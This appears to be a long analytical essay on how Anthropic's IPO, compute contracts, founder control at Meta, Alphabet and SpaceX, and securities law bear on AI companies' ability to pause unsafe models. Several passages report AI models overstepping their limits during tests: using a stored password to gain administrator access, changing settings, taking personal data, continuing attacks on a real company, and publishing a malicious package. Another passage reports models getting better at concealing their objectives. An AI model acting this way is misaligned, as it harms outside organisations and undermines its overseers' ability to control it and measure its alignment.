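| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to put it right; otherwise Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |

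The exceptions mainly protect Anthropic from its suppliers' failures. If Amazon delivered everything on time and Anthropic stopped training a model because it was dangerous, Anthropic would still owe the minimum. Spread evenly over the contracts' terms, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year. That is half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, and would be nearly three-quarters if revenue fell 30%.

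Most of Anthropic's other contracts are probably similar. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) relays a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, which listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would have to pay it regardless of use.

The agreement with SpaceXAI may be easier to leave. When SpaceX disclosed it in May 2026, it was worth $1.25 billion a month and either side could end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). The companies have since expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month, and they may have changed the exit clause. If they kept it, Anthropic could give notice, pay about $9 billion for the last three months and then save $37 billion a year. But SpaceX, which develops competing models,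 could use the same clause to cut off Anthropic's access to the computing.

Renting computing capacity for shorter periods would make it easier for Anthropic to pause, but this is expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. If revenue had held up without that spending, the company would have reported an operating profit. Long contracts are cheaper partly because Anthropic takes on the risk that it will not need the capacity.

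If Anthropic let all the short-term capacity lapse, it would save about $20 billion a year, almost exactly the revenue it would lose in the 30% example, so a one-year pause would be much less expensive. It could also put more of this flexibility into future contracts, for instance by negotiating the right to defer payments while it holds back a model for safety reasons. Suppliers would presumably charge for that too, and a board that wants the option to pause should know the price before it signs.

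### The pauses Anthropic has already made

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model.

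The delay protected the public, since criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy of the model. It also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, so shareholders who cared only about money might have approved of it. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would stop work on a model that was profitable and dangerous only to other people.

Anthropic also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning after its models reached real computer systems during testing. A testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. In one case, an early version of a model was trying to complete a task that turned out to be impossible. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system, changed settings and obtained somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that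 the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

Like OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped work when its models had already harmed outsiders. These halts are good evidence that Anthropic can interrupt its work while preparing for a listing, but poor evidence that it would do so because of a worrying test result alone.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The 2026 pauses may have delayed some revenue, but its quarterly sales still more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. The warning is more relevant to a longer pause, which Anthropic may soon have to consider. In the amended prospectus, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which Rijo says would trigger extra safety rules. If Anthropic could not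 satisfy those rules in time, it would have to delay a model or change its policy again.

### How a falling share price puts pressure on the founders

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so the founders could ignore a falling share price and keep their positions. But the company needs employees, loans and perhaps more money from shareholders, and a low share price makes all of these more expensive.

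Employees would be the first to notice if a long pause lowered the share price. Suppose an engineer holds 12,000 shares, worth about $1 million at the offer price. If the price halved, she would lose about $500,000, and a rival might offer to make up the difference. Anthropic could give her another 12,000 shares, but it would then have to give out twice as much of the company to pay its staff the same amount.

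A lock-up limits how many shares existing holders can sell after the IPO. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. In all, holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares before the full lock-up ends, more than three times the number in the IPO. The National Law Review counted about 23 dates or events that could release shares.

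The date when employees become free to sell their shares would be an awkward time to announce a pause. Employees who had waited months to sell would see their shares fall in value, and might sell quickly in case they fell further. Managers could be tempted to delay bad news, or the decision that would cause it, by a few weeks. The fear of losing a planned share sale probably contributed to the revolt at OpenAI in 2023.

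Some large shareholders would not react to a pause. Intropic, a firm that analyses share indexes, estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. These funds generally hold a share because it is in the index, and do not sell it over a decision they dislike. They could therefore soften the fall in the share price after a pause, but also after a reckless release.

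A lower share price would also worry lenders, because it would make it harder for the company to repay its debts by selling shares. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one step below the grade that cautious investors usually require. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has also arranged $42 billion of notes with Broadcom, at 9% interest, to pay for renting chips. The interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Deferring interest saves cash during a short pause, but the growing debt makes a long pause more dangerous.

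Some of Anthropic's funding depends more directly on growth. Google can make $30 billion conditional on revenue targets. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reported that Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. A pause that reduced Anthropic's revenue might therefore also cut off its access to this money. Google and Amazon don't need a vote or a board seat to have this influence, which is similar to the staged funding in Weiss's model. A private company could sign the same agreements, so staying private would not have protected Anthropic from them.

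If Anthropic ran short of cash, it could sell more shares. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would have to sell about 600 million. At half that price it would have to sell 1.2 billion, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. The founders would keep their majority of the votes, but their shares would be worth less.

Anthropic should not need such a sale soon. Even with a 30% drop in revenue and the new computing bills, it would have nearly $200 billion after a year. The founders could probably withstand a low share price for that long if enough employees stayed. By the third year of falling or flat revenue, they would have to persuade new investors to fund the pause, and those investors could refuse.

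## Founder-controlled listed companies: Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Like Anthropic's founders, the founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX can outvote public shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Muse models. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, the parent of Google, which develops the Gemini models. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI and listed in June 2026. No charity or trust chooses these companies' directors. Meta and Alphabet have been public for many years, so their records show how shareholders act on their concerns when they cannot win a vote.

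### How a small stake becomes a majority

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, although the share counts imply that he owns only about 13.5% of the company.

Alphabet too has shares with ten votes each (Class B), as well as Class C shares, which have no votes and make up 45% of the total. It pays employees in Class C shares, so it can issue new shares every year without reducing the founders' votes. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Their Class B shares amount to about 6% of the company, not counting any other shares they own. Shareholders campaigning for equal votes put the founders' ownership at under 11%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet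 Inc.)*.

Musk has 42.5% of SpaceX's equity and 83.8% of its votes. *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control* (To Vima) gives these as the figures after the listing, but *SpaceX IPO Filing Locks In Musk's Control and Curbs Shareholder Rights* (Particle News) gives them as those before it, so his current share may be slightly lower. Fortune (2026) reports that he has over 50% of the shares, but may be confusing shares with votes.

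| Company | Founders in control | Share of votes | Share of equity | Founders' loss if the company's value falls by $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | $1.4 billion |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 52.7% | 6–11% | $0.6–1.1 billion |
| SpaceX | Musk | 83.8% | 42.5% | $4.3 billion |

Musk would therefore bear a much larger share of his company's losses than the others would of theirs, whether from a delay or a disaster.

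Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed, the remaining 47.3% of the votes would decide. Neither of them runs Alphabet day to day. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to a board that the two founders can replace if they agree. Zuckerberg and Musk are chief executives of the companies they control, so each could lose his job only with his own consent.

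### What Meta's shareholders asked for

The shareholder services firm Proxy Impact has pressed Meta about child safety since 2019, according to its *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety*. In 2024, shareholders proposed that Meta set targets for reducing harm to children on its platforms and publish figures every year. PRI's *Child Safety Online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records that 18.46% of all votes were in favor. Among votes that management did not control, support was 59.1%. A child-safety proposal in 2023 won 53.8% of the votes outside management's control. Investors managing $3.6 trillion also wrote to Meta in 2024 and named child protection as one of their main concerns.

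In 2025, 18 institutional investors backed another request for Meta to assess whether it had reduced harm to children, according to Business Wire's *Shareholders to Demand Action from Mark Zuckerberg and Meta on Child Safety*. The next year, shareholders asked for a report on whether Meta could link its executives' pay to child safety. In the proposal, which IPJC (2026) published, they warned that government action over child safety could cost billions in fines and lost users.

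Meta held that vote on 27 May 2026, along with votes on two proposals about AI. One was for a report on the risks of misusing outside data to develop AI, and the other was for an assessment of Meta's use of people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize advertising and content.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives only combined vote totals, so the blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, estimated other shareholders' votes by subtracting Zuckerberg's. The AI data proposal received 504 million votes in favor and 4,447 million against. If Zuckerberg cast all of his 3,419 million votes against it, other shareholders cast 1,028 million against, and 32.9% of their votes (504 million of 1,532 million) were in favor.

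| Meta proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assessment of chatbot data | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal to give all shares equal votes, but the AI and child-safety proposals would have failed even without his votes. Neither AI proposal was a request for Meta to hold back a dangerous model, so these results are weak evidence of how shareholders would react to such a request.

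Surprisingly, support for child safety proposals at Meta fell from 59.1% to 11.1% in two years, while lawsuits against the company increased. The proposals made different demands, and an investor may want figures on harm to children but prefer to leave executives' pay to the board. Even so, the 2026 vote makes it hard to argue that Meta's shareholders consistently push for safety. Corpgov estimates that Zuckerberg received 79.4% of the other shareholders' votes, enough to keep his board seat without his own.

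Zuckerberg also chairs the board. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder group, argued that a board whose chair sets the agenda can discuss only what he chooses. In 2024, most independent shareholders supported a resolution to limit that power. Meta replies that its lead independent director acts as a counterweight and that the independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting. They could discuss a worrying model there, but Zuckerberg could replace them if they objected to its release.

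### What the states could enforce

In 2023, 29 state attorneys general sued Meta, accusing it of misleading the public about the risks of Facebook and Instagram to young people. Others joined later. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta agreed to settle. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion would go to the states and another $5.3 billion depended on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) gives a slightly lower maximum. Meta denied the allegations, and the agreement still needed a judge's approval.

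Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). If the total reaches $18 billion, that is $1.8 billion a year, or about 2% of Meta's 2025 operating profit. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta, so he would bear about $2.4 billion of the total. Other shareholders would bear the remaining $15.6 billion, although they could not have outvoted him on any of the decisions that led to the lawsuit.

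The states obtained much more than the shareholders had requested in 2024, when they wanted Meta to publish its own figures. Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It must also hire an independent auditor with wide access to its information. This makes Meta more accountable to the states than to its outside shareholders, because the auditor can check its figures and take any concerns directly to the attorneys general, who can go to court.

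Meta might not have avoided the settlement even if Zuckerberg had had fewer votes. The shareholders' proposals were requests, which the board could have declined even if they had passed. Much of the alleged harm had also happened before most independent shareholders backed a child-safety proposal in 2023, the year the states sued. But investors recognized the danger three years before it cost them billions, and they could not make Zuckerberg act on it by voting.

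The settlement also deals with a problem that a shareholder vote at one company cannot solve. Teenagers locked out of Instagram after two hours may move to TikTok. Some of Meta's obligations therefore become stricter if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, such as a daily limit of one hour instead of two and a larger payment by Meta. A government could use similar conditional terms to persuade several AI developers to pause together.

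However, the states took three years to reach a settlement. A company can gradually make a social network safer in that time, but it cannot recall an AI model once criminals have copied it.

### Alphabet's votes on AI

Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals on 5 June 2026, four of them explicitly about AI. The board opposed all ten, and they all failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the votes would have gone without the Class B shares, assuming that all those shares voted with the board.

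| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

As at Meta, the founders had enough votes to defeat the AI proposals, but the proposals would probably have failed anyway. The founders' votes did change the result on the proposal for equal voting rights. They also secured approval of the executives' pay, which won only an estimated 40.7% of the other votes.

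These estimates may not reliably show how shareholders would vote if they had the power to win. A fund manager who knows that a proposal will fail can safely support it as a protest, which would exaggerate support for AI oversight, or vote with the board without studying the subject, which would understate it.

The Audit Committee proposal came closest to addressing who supervises dangerous models. The board replied that its directors already had technical expertise and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee's creation as the only sign of a proposal influencing the company, but the evidence for that is thin. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the chair, John Hennessy, attributes the committee to changing regulatory and operational risks, including those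 of new technology. The committee met once in 2025.

Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and its Audit Committee covers financial matters and the reliability of the company's infrastructure. Neither committee's outlined duties include approving or stopping a model. This suggests that managers under Pichai decide whether to release a Gemini model and the board supervises them in general terms.

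If Google released a model that helped criminals attack a power grid, shareholders would want to know whether Pichai had approved the release himself, whether anyone had objected, and whether the committee had seen the test results. OpenAI's rules at least make clear who decides. Without a named decision-maker, Google's shareholders would struggle to decide whom to blame, and the founders' votes would prevent them from removing anyone.

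### SpaceX closes most of the remaining routes

Musk is SpaceX's chair, chief executive and chief technology officer. Sen, Kerber and McGee conclude from the company's registration statement that only Musk himself can dismiss him. SpaceX is also a controlled company, so its board does not need a majority of independent directors.

Before SpaceX's listing, CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City sent a letter of protest. Their objections included permanent extra votes for Musk, restrictions on removing him and barriers to lawsuits, according to The Texas Lawbook. Bruce Herbert, chief executive of a Seattle firm, told Sen and colleagues that the arrangement "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

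SpaceX's bylaws restrict shareholder lawsuits. Investors must bring their claims before a private arbitrator instead of a court, and they give up jury trials and class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) calls the arbitration requirement conditional, so some claims may still reach a court. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that these rules may make claims more expensive and discourage people from bringing them.

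Suppose SpaceX told investors that it tested its AI models thoroughly, and then a badly tested model caused a disaster that halved the share price. A retired teacher who had lost $5,000 would have to bring a claim alone, and her lawyer could easily cost more than the loss. In a class action, she could share the legal costs with thousands of other shareholders.

Arbitration is also usually private. The public learned from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's safety committee had twice requested delays. If investors brought a similar claim against SpaceX in arbitration, the evidence might never become public.

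SpaceX's rules still allow derivative suits, but only by holders of at least 3% of the stock. That stake would be worth about $37 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Derivative suits can succeed against a controlling founder. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other Meta directors agreed to settle one over privacy for $190 million. At SpaceX, only a handful of very large investors could bring a similar suit, and they may prefer to stay on good terms with Musk.

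SpaceX also relies on Texas law to limit shareholder proposals. The National Law Review reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, warned about the high ownership thresholds for submitting one. Meta's investors could at least put child safety to a vote and show that most independent shareholders were worried. SpaceX investors with similar worries about an AI model may be unable to get a proposal onto the ballot.

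SpaceX used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus (about 15%) for risk factors, and Anthropic used 93 of 335 (about 28%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX also had to cover the risks of rockets and satellites, so it probably had less room for AI than these figures suggest. However, page counts are a poor measure of how seriously either company takes safety.

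The listing is also too recent to show whether public shareholders change how SpaceXAI, as the AI business is now called, tests and releases its models. There is little reason to expect these shareholders to push it towards caution, because they have little power to vote, sue or make proposals. They can sell their shares, and Musk would lose a great deal on paper if they did, because he owns so much of the company.

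### Should founders' votes expire?

Dual-class shares are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

Ritter also found that, since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is consistent with the view that a founder with secure control can plan for the long term. Another explanation is that investors accept weak voting rights only from the most promising companies, which would have done well anyway.

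Google listed in 2004 and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012, so three years is a short part of their history. A founder who understood the market at the listing may understand it less well 20 years later, and usually owns a smaller stake by then.

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with any stake above 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1%. If the founder owns 30% at the listing and later sells down to 10%, their share of the votes falls from 81% to 53%, still a majority. But their share of a $1 billion loss from a bad decision falls from $300 million to $100 million.

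The usual remedy is an expiry date on founders' extra votes, after which every share has one vote. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have asked their boards to phase out the extra votes within about seven years, and the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, recommends the same period. A seven-year limit starting at listing would have ended the extra votes of Google's founders in 2011 and Zuckerberg's in 2019. Meta's board answers that its structure lets managers focus on the long term and that various studies, which it doesn't name in its reply, have found no harm to performance.

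The financial case for an expiry date does not necessarily apply to AI safety. If Zuckerberg's extra votes had expired in 2019, power over Meta in 2026 would have rested with the shareholders who mostly voted against the AI and child-safety proposals. They might also have been less patient with an expensive delay, but they could have dismissed him after a catastrophe. A date fixed years in advance also does not depend on how dangerous the company's technology has become. Anthropic's founders' share instead expires when too few founders remain, and it could last even longer.

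### A founder who can wait

Zuckerberg's control of Meta lets him delay a product for safety reasons without the risk that shareholders will dismiss him. In September 2026, as leaders of rival companies called for slower AI development, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

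Zuckerberg probably did not need this protection. Meta made an operating profit of $83.3 billion in 2025, and shareholders who proposed the chatbot assessment noted that advertising had brought in 97% of its revenue in early 2024. Meta can keep selling advertisements while it delays a Muse model, so its shareholders had much less reason to object than they would at a company that depends on selling access to its models. Zuckerberg also had an interest in mentioning the delay, since it supported his argument that companies could manage the risks themselves.

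There is better evidence that Zuckerberg has resisted investors over spending. In October 2025, Meta lost $214 billion in value because of alarm about its AI spending, according to the pension plan that proposed equal votes. At his current stake, Zuckerberg's share of that loss would be about $29 billion. Meta kept expanding its data centres and in January 2026 announced agreements to support up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear energy. A founder who can withstand a loss that large could also hold back a model for months. But Zuckerberg accepted this loss in order to build AI faster, while the shareholders who objected wanted him to spend less.

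A founder's control therefore makes the company's caution depend heavily on one person's judgment, or two people's at Alphabet. That could be an advantage if the founder is unusually worried about AI and the shareholders are not, and the 2026 votes suggest that many shareholders are not. It is dangerous if the founder is careless, because shareholders who change their minds after a disaster still cannot remove him. Zuckerberg would probably keep his seat today even if every share had one vote. Equal votes would therefore help outside shareholders little in ordinary times and most after a serious accident, when they would have a reason to use them.

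A company could try to protect its founder from dismissal for delaying a release, while still allowing the founder to lose control for recklessness. Its charter might, for example, cancel the founder's extra votes if a court or regulator finds that the company released a model despite knowing of a serious danger. Such a clause would need precise definitions of danger and knowledge, and a founder might respond by making sure nobody put a warning in writing. Founders would also have to agree to the clause, probably before the listing, while investors could still refuse to buy the shares.

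## What a listing adds in law: disclosure, investor suits and whistleblower protection

Shareholders who cannot outvote a company's founders can still sue the company if it misleads them. A listing makes these suits a more serious threat and gives legal protection to some employees who report that the company has lied.

### What Anthropic's prospectus made public

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that four of its models had gained access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had already made all four incidents public, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called them "previously undisclosed". It described three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed the fourth, a January break-in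 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. OffSeq, a website that tracks security threats, also mentions the stored passwords, changed settings and personal data in its summary of the September report.

The July post contained details that matter for judging the models. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four test runs, and in all four it continued after eventually recognizing that the company was real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the post had not noticed anything.

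The month-long delay in training a new model does seem to have been new information. The session lengths may have been too, since Anthropic had not given them in July. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* adds that the company relies on indicators that can lag, and might recognize a sharp acceleration in AI development only after it had happened.

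Prospectus law cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic missed the January break-in on its first search. It found the break-in in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records for an outside review by METR.

Disclosure law is more useful when a company knows the facts and would rather not share them. While Anthropic was still private, members of Congress asked it for information about the incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained of the company's "unwillingness" to provide that information. A company can refuse such a request unless Congress issues a subpoena, but it takes a serious legal risk if it leaves an important fact out of a prospectus.

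Anthropic also warned, CBS News reported, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If a model caused $1 trillion of damage and insurers paid almost nothing, the roughly $250 billion in cash that Anthropic had after its listing would cover a quarter of the damage, and lenders and cloud suppliers would want some of that money too. Shareholders have been warned that they could lose everything they paid for their shares, but they could lose no more than that, so the victims would bear most of the cost.

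The risk section grew from about 80 pages in the confidential draft to more than 90 in the public filing. The SEC's staff may have asked for some of the additions. The SEC usually publishes its letters to a company some weeks after the share sale, so outsiders may be able to see whether the staff questioned any of the safety claims.

### Liability for a false prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They can sue if it misstated an important fact, or left out a fact that the law required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. The possible defendants are the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that managed the sale.

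Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, so they have a personal reason to check safety claims before the sale.

Anthropic's incidents show how an honest mistake can happen. The company told its models they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew this was false. Suppose another company writes in its prospectus, in equally good faith, that it runs all its cybersecurity tests offline, and sells its shares at $83. A model then escapes through an open connection and cripples a chain of hospitals. The mistake becomes public, and the share price falls to $60.

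An investor who bought 100 shares in the offering sells them and claims her loss of $23 a share, or $2,300. The company proves that $8 of the fall came from a general drop in the stock market, so it owes her $15 a share, or $1,500. The hospitals' patients cannot claim under section 11 because they did not buy shares. They would have to sue under other law, such as negligence.

An investor who bought on the exchange at $97 would have lost $37 a share, but he too could recover at most $15, because Section 11 does not compensate him for anything he paid above the offer price. He would also have to show that his shares came from the offering. The US Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), and it is very hard to meet when insiders' existing shares reach the market at the same time. Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares from the first day, so people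 who bought Anthropic shares on the exchange might have this problem.

### Reports and fraud suits after the listing

A listed company must publish audited annual accounts and regular interim reports, and announce certain events within days. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, expects listed AI companies to release much more information, partly because investors will ask questions and companies will want investors' trust (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

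These duties mainly cover material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would consider important. Safety researchers may learn a great deal from a near miss in a test, but if it costs the company nothing, the company might not have to report it. The SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents concerns threats to a company's own systems and data, so it may not apply when a company's model breaks into another organization's systems.

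Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5 if a company misleads them in a later report. They must show that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their losses. If the company in the example had made its claim in an annual report instead of the prospectus, the investors would probably lose, because the company honestly believed that its tests were offline. They would have a much better case if an engineer had told the chief executive about the open connection a month earlier.

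A listing makes it practical for large groups to sue under the rule. An investor who buys shares in a private round normally has to prove that they relied on the false statement. When shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects the company's public statements and that everyone who bought at that price relied on those statements. Thousands of buyers can then join one class action. If they bought 500 million shares and lost $15 on each because of the falsehood, their claim would be $7.5 billion.

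A 1995 law gives companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. In a private suit, a company is not liable for such a statement if the statement is labeled as forward-looking and comes with meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the people responsible knew it was false. The safe harbor does not cover statements made in an IPO, when investors have no earlier reports to check the company's promises against.

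| What the company says | In its IPO prospectus | In a later report |
|---|---|---|
| "We run all our cyber tests offline", which is false | Liable even for an honest mistake | Liable only if it knew or was reckless |
| "We will monitor every test by June", which it does not do | No safe harbor, though a court may consider the warnings around the statement | Usually protected if it gave meaningful warnings |
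| Nothing about how it runs its tests | Liable if the law required the information, or if other statements were misleading without it | Usually not liable under Rule 10b-5 unless other statements were misleading without it |

The last row follows from *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a listed company to say as little as possible about its safeguards, so fraud suits could make companies' safety claims rarer as well as more reliable.

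California's AI safety law, SB 53, works against this by requiring large developers to publish their safety rules. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can enforce it against both private and listed companies. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the class action in the example would be a far greater financial threat.

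### What a warning can and cannot excuse

A risk warning gives a company less protection from investor suits if it describes an event that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Alphabet knew that a software fault had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+, but it did not mention the fault in its reports and told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021, an appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

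This probably helps explain why Anthropic included the four incidents. If it had written only that its models might one day break into outside systems, investors could have accused it of hiding that they already had. The law thus made it hard for Anthropic to leave out what it had chosen to disclose in its blog posts.

But a prospectus does not oblige a company to be careful. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", but the words were not legally binding. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic's draft prospectus left out its spending on safety, but the company had said separately that safety received about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. If Anthropic halved that share next year, shareholders would probably have no fraud claim unless the company had led them to believe that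 the share was still 6%.

### Companies that make investors sue alone

Class actions are a serious threat only where a company's rules and the local law allow them. A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and companies normally ask the SEC to speed this up. The SEC used to discourage companies from forcing shareholders into arbitration, and a company that did so risked having that request refused. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the SEC changed its policy in September 2025. The SEC's view is now that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and that its own job is to make sure companies disclose them.

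SpaceX was the first major company to take advantage of this when it listed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications* describes the company's bylaws, which require most claims, including those over a false prospectus, to start in the Texas Business Court. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas court would have to decline them, and they would then go to arbitration in Houston. The bylaws ban class actions in both court and arbitration, but they allow SpaceX to combine shareholders' claims.

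The investor who was owed $1,500 would probably give up under these rules. Most of the $7.5 billion claim might disappear in the same way, removing much of the company's financial reason to describe its safeguards accurately. But lawyers interviewed for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) thought SpaceX could face an impractical number of arbitrations, and expected somebody to challenge the rules in court. The ban on class actions in the Texas court looks more vulnerable than the ban in arbitration, which Supreme Court decisions strongly support.

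Anthropic would probably find it harder to adopt the same rules because it is a Delaware company. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law appears to prevent companies from sending all such claims to arbitration, though a court might decide that federal law overrides it.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong also makes companies liable for false prospectuses, but it has no American-style class actions, so small investors depend more on the regulator. In 2012 the regulator obtained a court order that made Hontex, a fabric maker, offer about HK$1 billion to buy back shares it had sold under a false prospectus. The regulator could seek a similar order if an AI developer misdescribed its safeguards.

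### Who can enforce the public benefit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors must balance a public benefit against other interests. Its charter defines that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Directors must weigh a hospital patient's interests, for example, but she cannot sue them for failing to do so.

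Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The website of the technology company SoftwareSeni gives the same figures. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $28 billion. A holding of $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which 200 people could reach with $10,000 each. The listing made it much easier to meet the threshold for this kind of suit. By comparison, shareholders need a 10% holding to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust.

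Shareholders would find such a suit hard to win. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and decide in a way that some person of sound judgment would approve. Like OpenAI's directors, they could argue that the revenue from a worrying model pays for safety research. The statute also shields directors from most claims for damages over balancing decisions, so shareholders could realistically hope only for a court order.

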